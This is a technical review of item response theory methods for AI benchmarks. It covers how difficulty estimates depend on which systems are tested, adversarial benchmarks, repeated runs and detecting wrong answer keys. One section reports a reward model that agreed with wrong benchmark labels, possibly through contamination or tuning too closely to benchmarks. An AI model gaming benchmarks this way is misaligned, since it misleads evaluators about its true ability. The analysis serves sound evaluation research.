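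If the one-parameter model is correct, the choice of systems doesn't change that either, apart from sampling error. For a system of ability θ and two instances with difficulties b₁ and b₂,

chance of solving only the first / chance of solving only the second = exp(θ − b₁) / exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁)

A system's ability cancels out, so the estimated difference in difficulty between the two instances is the same, on average, whether the systems tested are weak or strong. This is a good reply to Hernández-Orallo's objection, but it works only if instances have the same order of difficulty for every system.

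### Removing one family of systems

Suppose instance 1 is a long sum and instance 2 is a question in French. Ten systems from family A are good at arithmetic, and ten from family B are good at French:

| Systems | Solved only inst. 1 | Solved only inst. 2 | Solved both | Share solving inst. 1 | Share solving inst. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 90% | 50% |
| Family B | 1 | 7 | 2 | 30% | 90% |
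| All 20 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 60% | 70% |

Applying the ratio above to all 20 systems gives an estimate of ln(8/6), or 0.29, for how much harder instance 1 is than instance 2. Without family B, the estimate is ln(1/5), or −1.61, so instance 2 is harder.

Adding near-copies of systems can have the same effect as removing systems. If someone adds ten slightly modified versions of the family A systems that get the same results as the originals, 70% of the resulting 30 systems solve instance 1 and 63% solve instance 2, which reverses the order again. Hundreds of derivatives of one popular open model could largely determine which instances count as hard.

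Whether this happens in practice depends on how much model families specialise, which is another way of asking whether models have one ability or several. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of specialisation in results on MMLU's school politics questions. When they plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the right answer, the models formed separate bands, one of which was mostly models derived from Mistral's.

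### Benchmarks built from failures

Benchmark builders sometimes make an adversarial benchmark by collecting instances that existing systems get wrong. Scores then depend directly on which systems the builder used. Suppose systems J and K each solve 800 of 1,000 questions and their errors are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the 200 questions that J failed, J scores 0% on the new benchmark and K scores about 80%. If the builder keeps only K's failures instead, the ranking reverses.

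Developers also train new systems on the collected failures and test them on more of the same kind, and the new systems' failures can supply the next benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) shows that a system's average score on such a benchmark mixes two effects. Having more hard instances in the test lowers the score, and training on hard instances may make the system better at them and worse at easy ones.

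Their main illustration uses CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured each photograph's difficulty by the average error of earlier systems on it. A neural network trained and tested on ordinary photographs was right 77% of the time. Another network of the same design, trained and tested on an adversarial set, was right 69% of the time. Half of the adversarial set was a random sample, and the other half was the hardest of the remaining photographs.

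The second network scored 76.7% on the ordinary photographs, so nearly all of the 8-point gap came from the harder test.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues separate the effects with the system characteristic curve, the plot of accuracy against difficulty. A system's average is

average accuracy = sum over difficulty bands of (share of instances in the band × accuracy in the band)

Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy instances, 80% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. On a test with 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard instances, it scores 79.5%. If the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, it scores 59%. The curve of accuracy against difficulty is the same in both cases, and anyone who knows the original mix can use the curve to calculate the original score. For the second CIFAR10 network, this calculation gave 76.4%, close to the measured 76.7%.

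The curves also show real changes in the systems. Networks trained on adversarial sets were generally worse than the ordinary network on easy and medium instances and better on the hardest ones. The losses were large for a simpler type of network, whose accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 43% to 34% after adversarial training.

The correction works only if the adversarial instances in each difficulty band are a random sample of the original instances in that band. When the researchers broke this condition by balancing the classes among the hard instances of a clothing dataset, the calculation gave 78.8% for the simpler network, which actually scored 75.0%.

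Real adversarial benchmarks often break the condition more severely than the experiment by Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, who selected hard instances using the same difficulty measure that they later used for the correction. Questions written to fool one chatbot may be nothing like ordinary questions of equal difficulty. The researchers accept that it may not be possible to correct for such changes.

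The difficulty on the horizontal axis also still depends on the results of a set of systems. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by requiring that those systems use techniques older than the adversarial selection. A measure taken from the instance itself, such as the blur in a photograph or the demand ratings described earlier, would remove the dependence.

### Few systems and many instances

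Adding questions to a benchmark makes the estimates of systems' abilities more precise, but does almost nothing for the difficulty of any one question. That takes more systems. In the one-parameter model, if the abilities are known,

standard error of a difficulty = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over the systems)

where P is each system's chance of solving the question. Since P(1 − P) is never above 0.25, the standard error with N systems is at least 2/√N. For the 66 models in the MMLU analysis described earlier, that is 0.25, and for the 252 models on OpenEval's best-covered dataset it is 0.13.

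These are the best cases, in which every system is exactly at the question's level. If all 66 systems are three units above it, the standard error is 0.58 and the 95% range is more than two units wide. It would take about 365 systems that strong to match the precision of 66 at the question's level. A set of mostly strong systems therefore has to be much larger to estimate the difficulty of easy questions precisely.

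Simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, with 25 to 1,000 systems, agree with the square-root rule, so halving the error takes about four times as many systems. Discrimination can be even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that when all the stronger systems succeed on an instance and all the weaker ones fail, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. With only a handful of systems, such a split can easily happen by chance.

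The usual standard errors also treat twenty fine-tuned versions of one model as twenty independent systems. In their analysis of rankings, Desai and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole model families instead of single models.

The shape of the ability distribution also matters, because the marginal method described earlier usually assumes a bell curve, while a benchmark's systems may form separate clusters, such as small open models and large commercial ones. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much these problems matter. They simulated response tables under three item response models, using question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, and analysed the tables with four estimation methods, covering 18,000 conditions.

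The classical methods could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable question parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with thousands of questions and a few dozen models may therefore have no dependable method, and a fit that finishes without an error message may still give unreliable estimates.

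Human data do not always follow a normal distribution either. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, analysed 504 sets of item responses from 273 studies and found skewed distributions, heavy tails and occasionally several peaks. Dropping the assumption of normality and refitting the whole model noticeably changed the results for some datasets. Evaluators of AI, however, have far fewer systems to work with than human testers have people, and nothing like a population to sample them from.

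### Answer probabilities as extra data

Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each system. On a multiple-choice question, some language models reveal the probability they give to each option. If the right option gets 60%, the researchers put 0.6 in the response table instead of 1 or 0. They then fit the two-parameter model by minimising

−[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

summed over all the cells, where q is the entry and P is the predicted chance of success. When q is 1 or 0, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, so both kinds of entry can go into one table.

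A probability of 0.6 is less noisy than a single sampled answer, which would be right 60% of the time. In the simulations, adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 systems with right-or-wrong results gave slightly more precise question parameters than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding a few systems with right-or-wrong results to 100 with probabilities increased the errors at first, because the method gives noisy and precise entries equal weight.

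The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers chose how much the simulated probabilities varied instead of measuring it on real models. They also assumed that a system's probability for the right answer equals its chance of being marked right, but this assumption fails on real data. They combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, one that reports probabilities and another, HELM, that reports right-or-wrong results. The combined table had 6,544 model entries, 22 of which were on both leaderboards. Those 22 models tended to get higher ability estimates from their HELM results.

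Much of the gap seems to come from how each leaderboard scored the answers. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability and each of three wrong options 20% gets 0.4 in the first table and would normally get 1 in HELM's. When the researchers counted only whether the right option had the highest probability, the two leaderboards' accuracies became much closer. A model's estimated ability can therefore change with the scoring method, even when the questions stay the same.

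The proposal also doesn't work for commercial models whose developers hide these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no simple probability for each option at the start.

### Resampling the systems

Despite these problems, the estimates can be fairly stable in practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tests this with 122 models and 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using the classical measures of difficulty and discrimination. In one check, the researchers drew 72 models at random, with repeats allowed, 1,000 times. They recalculated both measures each time and compared the results with those from their original set of 72 models. In another, they left out each of the 17 developers' models in turn and compared the results with those from all 122.

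| Check | Average correlation for difficulty | Average correlation for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random draws of 72 models | 0.992 | 0.973 |
| Leaving out one developer | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both correlations stayed above 0.98 even when either all 27 Qwen models or all 21 OpenAI models were left out, so no single developer's models determine which of these questions count as hard.

The correlations are high partly because the questions range from very easy to very hard, so small errors barely affect the overall order. The difficulty estimate for a single question is less certain. In the random draws, the 90% range for the share of models that solve a question was 17 percentage points wide on average, so a question that 60% of models solve could easily swap places with one that 65% solve.

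The second check also gives some idea of how similar one developer's models are. Its standard error for the share of models solving a question averages 0.072. For 122 unrelated models, it could not exceed √(0.25/122), or 0.045. The comparison is rough because some developers contributed far more models than others, but it suggests that the 122 models provide much less information than 122 unrelated ones would.

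Leaving out one developer also can't show how question difficulties will shift when the whole field changes. If every developer adopts a new training method that makes models much better at arithmetic, arithmetic questions will all become easier relative to other questions, and resampling older models would not predict this.

### Translating the questions

Researchers can also test the same systems under different conditions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. They tested just over 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on each benchmark. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately to each language and, for MMLU, to each of six subject areas within each language, for a total of 159 fitted models.

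Kendall's W measures how closely the languages agree in ranking the questions, and it is 1 when every language ranks them identically. Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give about 0.09. On the maths problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty in the one-parameter model. In the three-parameter model, it was 0.41 for the guessing parameter and only 0.18 for discrimination.

Difficulty transfers moderately well between languages, but discrimination hardly transfers at all. The rank correlation for difficulty varied widely by language pair, from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. The MMLU results were similar, and science subjects transferred better than the others.

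Estimation error does not fully explain why discrimination transfers weakly between languages. When Dhar and colleagues refitted the larger models to separate halves of the systems, the estimates within each language agreed strongly. Some questions kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language while others changed rank widely, so the instability comes from particular questions rather than whole languages.

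This affects the shortened benchmarks described earlier, because their designers often choose questions partly by discrimination. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the MMLU questions and checked how well it ranked models they had not used in the fitting. Under the two-parameter model, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93 when they used only the difficulties and 0.83 when they also used the discriminations. An evaluator who selects questions in English for use in Swahili should probably ignore discrimination.

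### Repeated runs and repeated marking

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same system can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. A 1 or 0 in the response table may therefore change if the test is repeated. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 used a tool to answer each of 200 questions about a scientific simulator four times. Its result changed between attempts on 118 questions, or 59%.

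Its total score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between runs. Averaging explains some of this stability. If 118 of 200 results were independent coin flips and the rest never changed, the score's standard deviation would be only about 2.7 points. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found even steadier scores on a different test. It ran each combination of model and prompt five times, and the standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.6 points, with no change in the ranking of the models.

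*GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta (2025) that an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, the agent would succeed on all eight runs for only about 2% of tasks. The agent therefore probably solved some tasks almost every time and others only by chance.

Turning off sampling randomness doesn't make results fully repeatable. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) cites Atıl and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs even at temperature 0 with fixed random seeds. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of wording by giving models each question in its original form and in five paraphrases, and most models changed some of their answers.

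Language models that mark answers add errors of their own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such judges compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly and reversed their verdicts about 14% of the time. Many of the 29 questions had no reversals, while others were close to a coin flip. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one automated judge changed its verdict on only 2.9% of chemistry answers over five passes, always in borderline cases. Another judge gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 repeated judgments. Faulty code can also change a result, as when HELM scored empty outputs as zero.

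The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If a system solves one instance every time, the table shows the lowest true success rate that is still plausible, meaning that a system with that rate would have at least a 5% chance of such a streak:

| Runs, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success shows little more than that the system can solve the instance. Five successes in five runs are enough to say that it usually does, and supporting a claim of 90% reliability takes 29 successes in 29 runs, or 45 in 46. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. *What the Window Does Not Contain* uses 20 runs per question, and 20 successes in 20 runs would support a claim of about 86% reliability.

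These numbers assume that the runs are independent and the conditions are constant. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the most common answers in two sets of 50 samples on the same questions. On the science benchmark GPQA, the most common answer differed between the sets 17% of the time even when the first set was almost unanimous. Random sampling alone would almost never produce this result, so something else must have differed between the sets. Spreading the runs over several days and sessions is therefore safer than doing them all at once.

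Repeated runs on the same systems are much less useful for estimating an instance's difficulty than runs on additional, unrelated systems. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one model the same question again can reduce the noise in its result but does not add another independent system. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 more answers to a question will usually learn more about its difficulty from ten runs on each of 100 unrelated systems than from 100 runs on each of ten.

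## Whether odd response patterns reveal faulty questions

When strong systems fail a question that weak ones solve, the answer key or the marking may be wrong, or the question may test a different skill that the weak systems are better at. Evaluators should correct or drop a question with a wrong key, but a question that tests a different skill may be worth keeping.

The noisy Cassini points showed that wrong labels can produce this pattern. To measure how often wrong labels are the cause, several recent studies of language-model benchmarks had people or other language models check the suspicious questions.

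### Three statistics and an expert review

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the habit of reporting average scores. If the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, the one-parameter model must hold. They prove that in that case no two questions can be negatively correlated across systems. They then calculate three statistics for each question, none of which should be negative:

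- **Average tetrachoric correlation:** the question's average correlation with every other question. The tetrachoric version assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity lies behind each right or wrong result, and estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities.
- **Scalability:** the sum of the question's covariances with all the others, divided by the spread that chance alone would produce.
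- **Item-total correlation:** classical discrimination, except that the total score includes the question itself.

The same argument works without the one-parameter model, as long as unidimensionality, monotonicity and local independence hold. The method can therefore apply to more benchmarks, since few fit the one-parameter model. But Truong and colleagues show that two sound questions can be negatively correlated when questions draw on several abilities.

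They applied the statistics to HELM results on nine benchmarks, with 40 to 91 language models on each. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than two simpler measures did, though each missed some that the others caught.

For each benchmark, experts then reviewed the 50 questions that looked worst by average tetrachoric correlation. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark with the highest precision, 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) were flawed.

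For comparison, people who checked the first 100 GSM8K questions found problems with about 30, so a reviewer who picked 50 questions without using any statistics might expect to find problems with about 15.

About 28 of those 30 problems were grading faults. HELM's grading program took the last number in each answer and compared it with the key, so it accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. The question and the key were both sound, so the right remedy was to fix the program.

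Other flagged questions were themselves faulty. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for 7 as a 3, so none of the options was correct. A safety benchmark asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" was slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher, because their stories contained no stereotype of a person.

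Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and report that it identified faulty ones with 98% precision. Only about 30 of those questions were faulty, so the figure more likely means that o1 judged 98 of the 100 correctly. The researchers recommend using results from 60 to 80 language models, from at least ten organisations, because the statistics became more accurate as the number and variety of models increased.

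### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 language models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the model has to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

Their method uses the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit, d, to the three-parameter one:

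P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here d is the chance that an extremely able system gives the answer in the key. It is usually close to 1. If the key is wrong, d should be close to 0, because able systems will reject the keyed answer.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove questions that carry too little information. These were 137 questions on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every model except the reward models (described below) gave the same answer. This left 19,164.
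2. Estimate the abilities of the language models from the 16,300 questions whose results correlate reasonably well with performance on similar questions. This keeps suspicious questions from distorting the ability scale.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Each time, choose the values of a, b and c that fit best, with a always positive.
4. Subtract the average log-likelihood of the d = 1 fit from that of the d = 0 fit. Flag the question if the difference is positive.

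As ability increases, the curve rises from c to 1 if d = 1 and falls from c to 0 if d = 0. The difference between the two fits therefore shows whether success on the question rises or falls with ability.

Suppose 30 models answer a question, ten each at abilities −1, 0 and 1, and 8, 5 and 2 of them match the answer key. A falling curve with a = 1.39, b = 0 and c = 1 reproduces these shares exactly and gives the actual results a geometric mean probability of 57%. No rising curve can do better than a flat line at 50%. The difference in average log probability is ln(0.57/0.50), or about 0.13, so the method flags the question.

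If the numbers are 2, 5 and 8, the difference is −0.13. If two models in each group match the key, a flat line at 20% fits best in both cases, so the difference is zero. The method therefore does not flag a question just because it is hard.

Fitting d freely and flagging the questions with the lowest values would be simpler, but one problem is that the fitted values cluster near 0 and 1. In this study, d was above 0.999 for 12,357 questions and below 0.001 for 151, so it could not rank the questions within either group.

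The other problem is that fitting software improves its estimates step by step from a starting point and can stop before it reaches the best solution. For one mislabelled question, the free fit stopped at d = 0.73, which looked only mildly suspicious. When the software started from a falling curve, it found the d = 0 solution. Fitting both versions separately avoids this problem.

### How accurate the flags are

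Land and Bikel compared their method with several others by checking how many of the top-ranked questions really had a wrong label:

| Method of ranking | Wrong labels in top 100 | Wrong labels in top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of d = 0 and d = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Lowest freely fitted d | 95% | 87% |
| Lowest correlation with results on the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% |
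| Lowest discrimination in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

Counting how many of the ten best models give an answer that differs from the answer key works nearly as well as the full method. In the top 200, the two differ by seven questions (190 against 183). The simple correlation does equally well in the top 100.

The advantage also disappears with fewer models. When Land and Bikel used only 15 models, the top-100 figures were 85.2% for their method and 84.7% for disagreement among the ten best. With seven models, their method did slightly worse than counting disagreements, so an evaluator with responses from only a few models may as well use the simpler count.

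The percentages in the table leave out questions with no clear best answer. If those count as faulty, 81% of the 874 flagged questions were faulty, compared with 78.6% of the 874 chosen by top-ten disagreement. About 3% of the unflagged questions, or roughly 550, were also faulty, so the method probably missed about four in ten of the faulty questions.

All these figures depend on labels that came largely from a language model. For each question outside GPQA, GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models for and against the answer key, then decided whether the key was right. This is partly circular, because the method flags questions on which strong models' answers differ from the key, and another strong model then judges whether the key is wrong.

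Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the response table barely changed the ranking, but the other strong models may make the same mistakes. People who reviewed the top flagged questions found that GPT-5.4 had detected many real errors, though it sometimes justified the answer key when the question had no clear answer. The 95% is therefore best read as agreement with a strong language model. The 84% from Truong and colleagues comes from their best benchmark, but human experts confirmed it.

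Land and Bikel treated all the answer keys in GPQA, the graduate science benchmark, as correct because experts had written and checked the questions. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions. They suggest that weak models guessed among the four options while strong models chose the same tempting wrong answer. Success then falls from about 25% to zero as ability rises. A wrong key could produce the same pattern, so no method that uses only right and wrong results can distinguish the two cases.

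### Where the wrong labels came from

Land and Bikel also read flagged questions by hand and found three common sources of error.

The most common cause of faulty questions was a mechanical rule for building the benchmark. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to one with factual errors that the builders inserted. In some pairs, the correct answer is also made very short and the flawed one detailed. The short answer can be so thin that the detailed one is more useful despite its error, but the rule still labels the short one as better. The method flagged 32% of the questions in RM-Bench's hard chat section, compared with 1% to 3% in its maths sections.

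Other errors came from older datasets. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14% of them. Errors from GSM8K also reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of one question, and correcting GSM8K does not remove them from those benchmarks.

The remaining questions had no single best answer. Some had duplicate options, and in others the right answer depended on a convention that the question did not state. One RM-Bench prompt asks, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" Both candidate answers treat it as a question about violence and refuse, so there is little reason to prefer either. The filter for ties had already removed this question, but similar ones remained, mostly lower in the ranking, where they account for much of the drop in precision.

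### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

A response pattern can also reveal odd behavior in a system. The 114 models included six reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models with the scores. On the benchmarks that ask for the best answer, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B's answers matched 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers.

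Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The benchmark questions may have got into the model's training data by accident, since its developers used 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. Or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks, for example by generating similar training data or by choosing the version with the best benchmark scores. The developers have not released the training data for this version, so outsiders cannot check it for overlap with the benchmarks.

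Agreement with wrong labels does not prove either explanation. A model that had learned elsewhere to prefer short answers would also agree with many of RM-Bench's mistakes. Still, the check takes almost no work once an evaluator has found the wrong labels, and a high rate of agreement is a good reason to distrust a model's position on the leaderboard.

### Faster statistics and checks on MMLU

Hardy and colleagues propose a statistic that does not require an item response model. For each pair of questions, they find the non-decreasing function of the result on one that best predicts the result on the other, and calculate the share of variance it explains. They give this share a plus or minus sign according to the direction of the relationship, then average the signed shares over all the pairs that include a given question. A low average suggests that the question may be faulty.

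They measured how well each statistic ranked known bad questions above good ones, using AUROC:

| Statistic | MMLU school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with the other questions | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Correlation with the score on the other questions | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

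The new coefficient is clearly better than the two bottom rows only on school maths. It should not differ much from an ordinary correlation on right-or-wrong data. If two questions are positively correlated, the best non-decreasing function predicts the average result on one question for each result on the other, and the share of variance explained is the squared correlation. If they are negatively correlated, the best such function is flat and explains nothing. By the published formula, the coefficient is therefore the square of the correlation, after any negative correlation is set to zero.

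The comparison may also favour correlations in general, because the labels of bad questions for the five MMLU subjects came from the review by Truong and colleagues, who used low correlations to choose which questions the experts saw. A faulty question with normal correlations could easily have gone unreviewed and been counted as good.

Speed is a more practical advantage. Computing all the simple pairwise statistics, including the new one, took 4 to 22 seconds per benchmark.

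*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses the ordinary correlation to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, whose developers had tried to remove poor questions. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro's questions had low discrimination, both overall and at most levels of difficulty. This is some evidence that the clean-up worked, although the paper tested different language models on the two benchmarks. Some MMLU-Pro questions still had low discrimination despite expert review.

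A correlation just below zero means little on its own. With 66 models, as in the MMLU analysis, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.12. If success on a very hard question is unrelated to general strength, the estimate will be negative about half the time.

According to the paper, a question may have low discrimination because it is faulty or because it tests a skill that few other questions in the benchmark require.

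### When the odd question tests a rare skill

Suppose a benchmark has 95 maths questions and 5 questions in Swahili, all with correct keys. Six systems take it:

| System | Maths (of 95) | Swahili (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| E | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| F | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each Swahili question correlates at −0.48 with the score on the other 99 questions, because the two systems that solve it are fairly weak at maths. An evaluator who deletes every question with a negative correlation would remove all five. The ranking stays the same, but the benchmark no longer contains any evidence that D and E can handle Swahili.

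Now suppose the benchmark has 50 questions of each kind, and every system gets about the same share of each kind right as before. D and E now have the highest totals, and the correlations change sign:

| Benchmark | Swahili question that D and E solve | Maths question that A, B and C solve |
|---|---|---|
| 95 maths, 5 Swahili | −0.48 | +0.93 |
| 50 maths, 50 Swahili | +0.94 | −0.46 |

Neither question has changed, and the maths question now looks faulty only because of the other questions in the benchmark. Repeatedly deleting questions that look faulty will tend to leave those that test whichever skill was most common at the start, and the correlations will improve as the benchmark gets narrower.

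This problem is less serious when most questions depend on one dominant ability, as those in capability tests seem to, and much worse for tests of behaviour. In a safety benchmark of mainly harmful requests, the harmless requests of OR-Bench-Hard would probably look faulty, because the models that refuse most readily do worst on them.

A screen that uses few models can flag many sound questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six language models by their performance on each benchmark and asked each model every question 20 times. They flagged a question if higher-ranked models did worse on it than lower-ranked ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with three different sets of six models. Depending on the set, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA questions and 4% to 28% of GSM8K questions.

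Half of GPQA is unlikely to be faulty, since experts wrote it and Land and Bikel flagged only 4% of its most carefully checked subset. With 20 answers per model, the test can detect a real but harmless difference, such as one model knowing more chemistry than the next model in the ranking. The wide range for GSM8K shows that the flags depend heavily on the models used. Hu and colleagues recommend using the flags only to choose questions for review, and list specialised models and marking errors among the possible causes of a flag.

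An odd question is less likely to be faulty if other questions show the same pattern. In the example, the five Swahili questions correlate perfectly with each other, whereas a question with an isolated wrong answer key usually doesn't match any others this way. Somebody still has to read the questions, though, because a group of related questions can also share a fault. HELM's grader penalised every model that wrote $7.00 instead of $7, which could make many sound questions about money look odd together.

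Hardy and colleagues accept that their coefficient may flag too many questions when a test covers several skills, and they suggest applying it within each topic. In the example, none of the five Swahili questions would then be flagged. This approach requires topic labels and enough questions on each topic, so it does not help with a skill that only one question tests. It is safer to delete a question only when a reviewer can say what is wrong with it.

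### Why checking matters more near the ceiling

As systems improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and no system matches a wrong key. A system that truly answers 60% of questions correctly is marked wrong on about 42%, and wrong keys account for 7% of those errors. A system that truly answers 98% correctly is marked wrong on about 5%, and wrong keys account for 61% of those errors.

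For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the language model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics. The first gain is hard to interpret because the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores cover different sets. The second is more convincing because the reviewers dropped only one of the 50 questions and repaired 29.

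Even new problems written by leading researchers can come with wrong solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and gave them to five AI agents. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers at first thought several more of its answers were wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

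The correlations described above would probably not have found these errors. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so a weak agent would almost never match a wrong key by luck. All five agents would probably be marked wrong, and identical scores can't correlate with anything. On a question with two options, a weak model that guesses will match a wrong key half the time, which produces the pattern these correlations detect. Land and Bikel's filter had removed the 27 questions on which every model except the reward models rejected the key, so they had to check those questions separately.

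The corrected results of Chandra and colleagues contain no odd patterns involving the best agent. With internet access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its intended solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. The best approach for an evaluator in this position is to have an expert check all of the strongest system's answers that do not match the key.

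Checking only the failures can raise a score but not lower it. If a system makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, its answer is marked correct and nobody reviews it. On four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the answers marked right as well would show how often the system and the key share a mistake.
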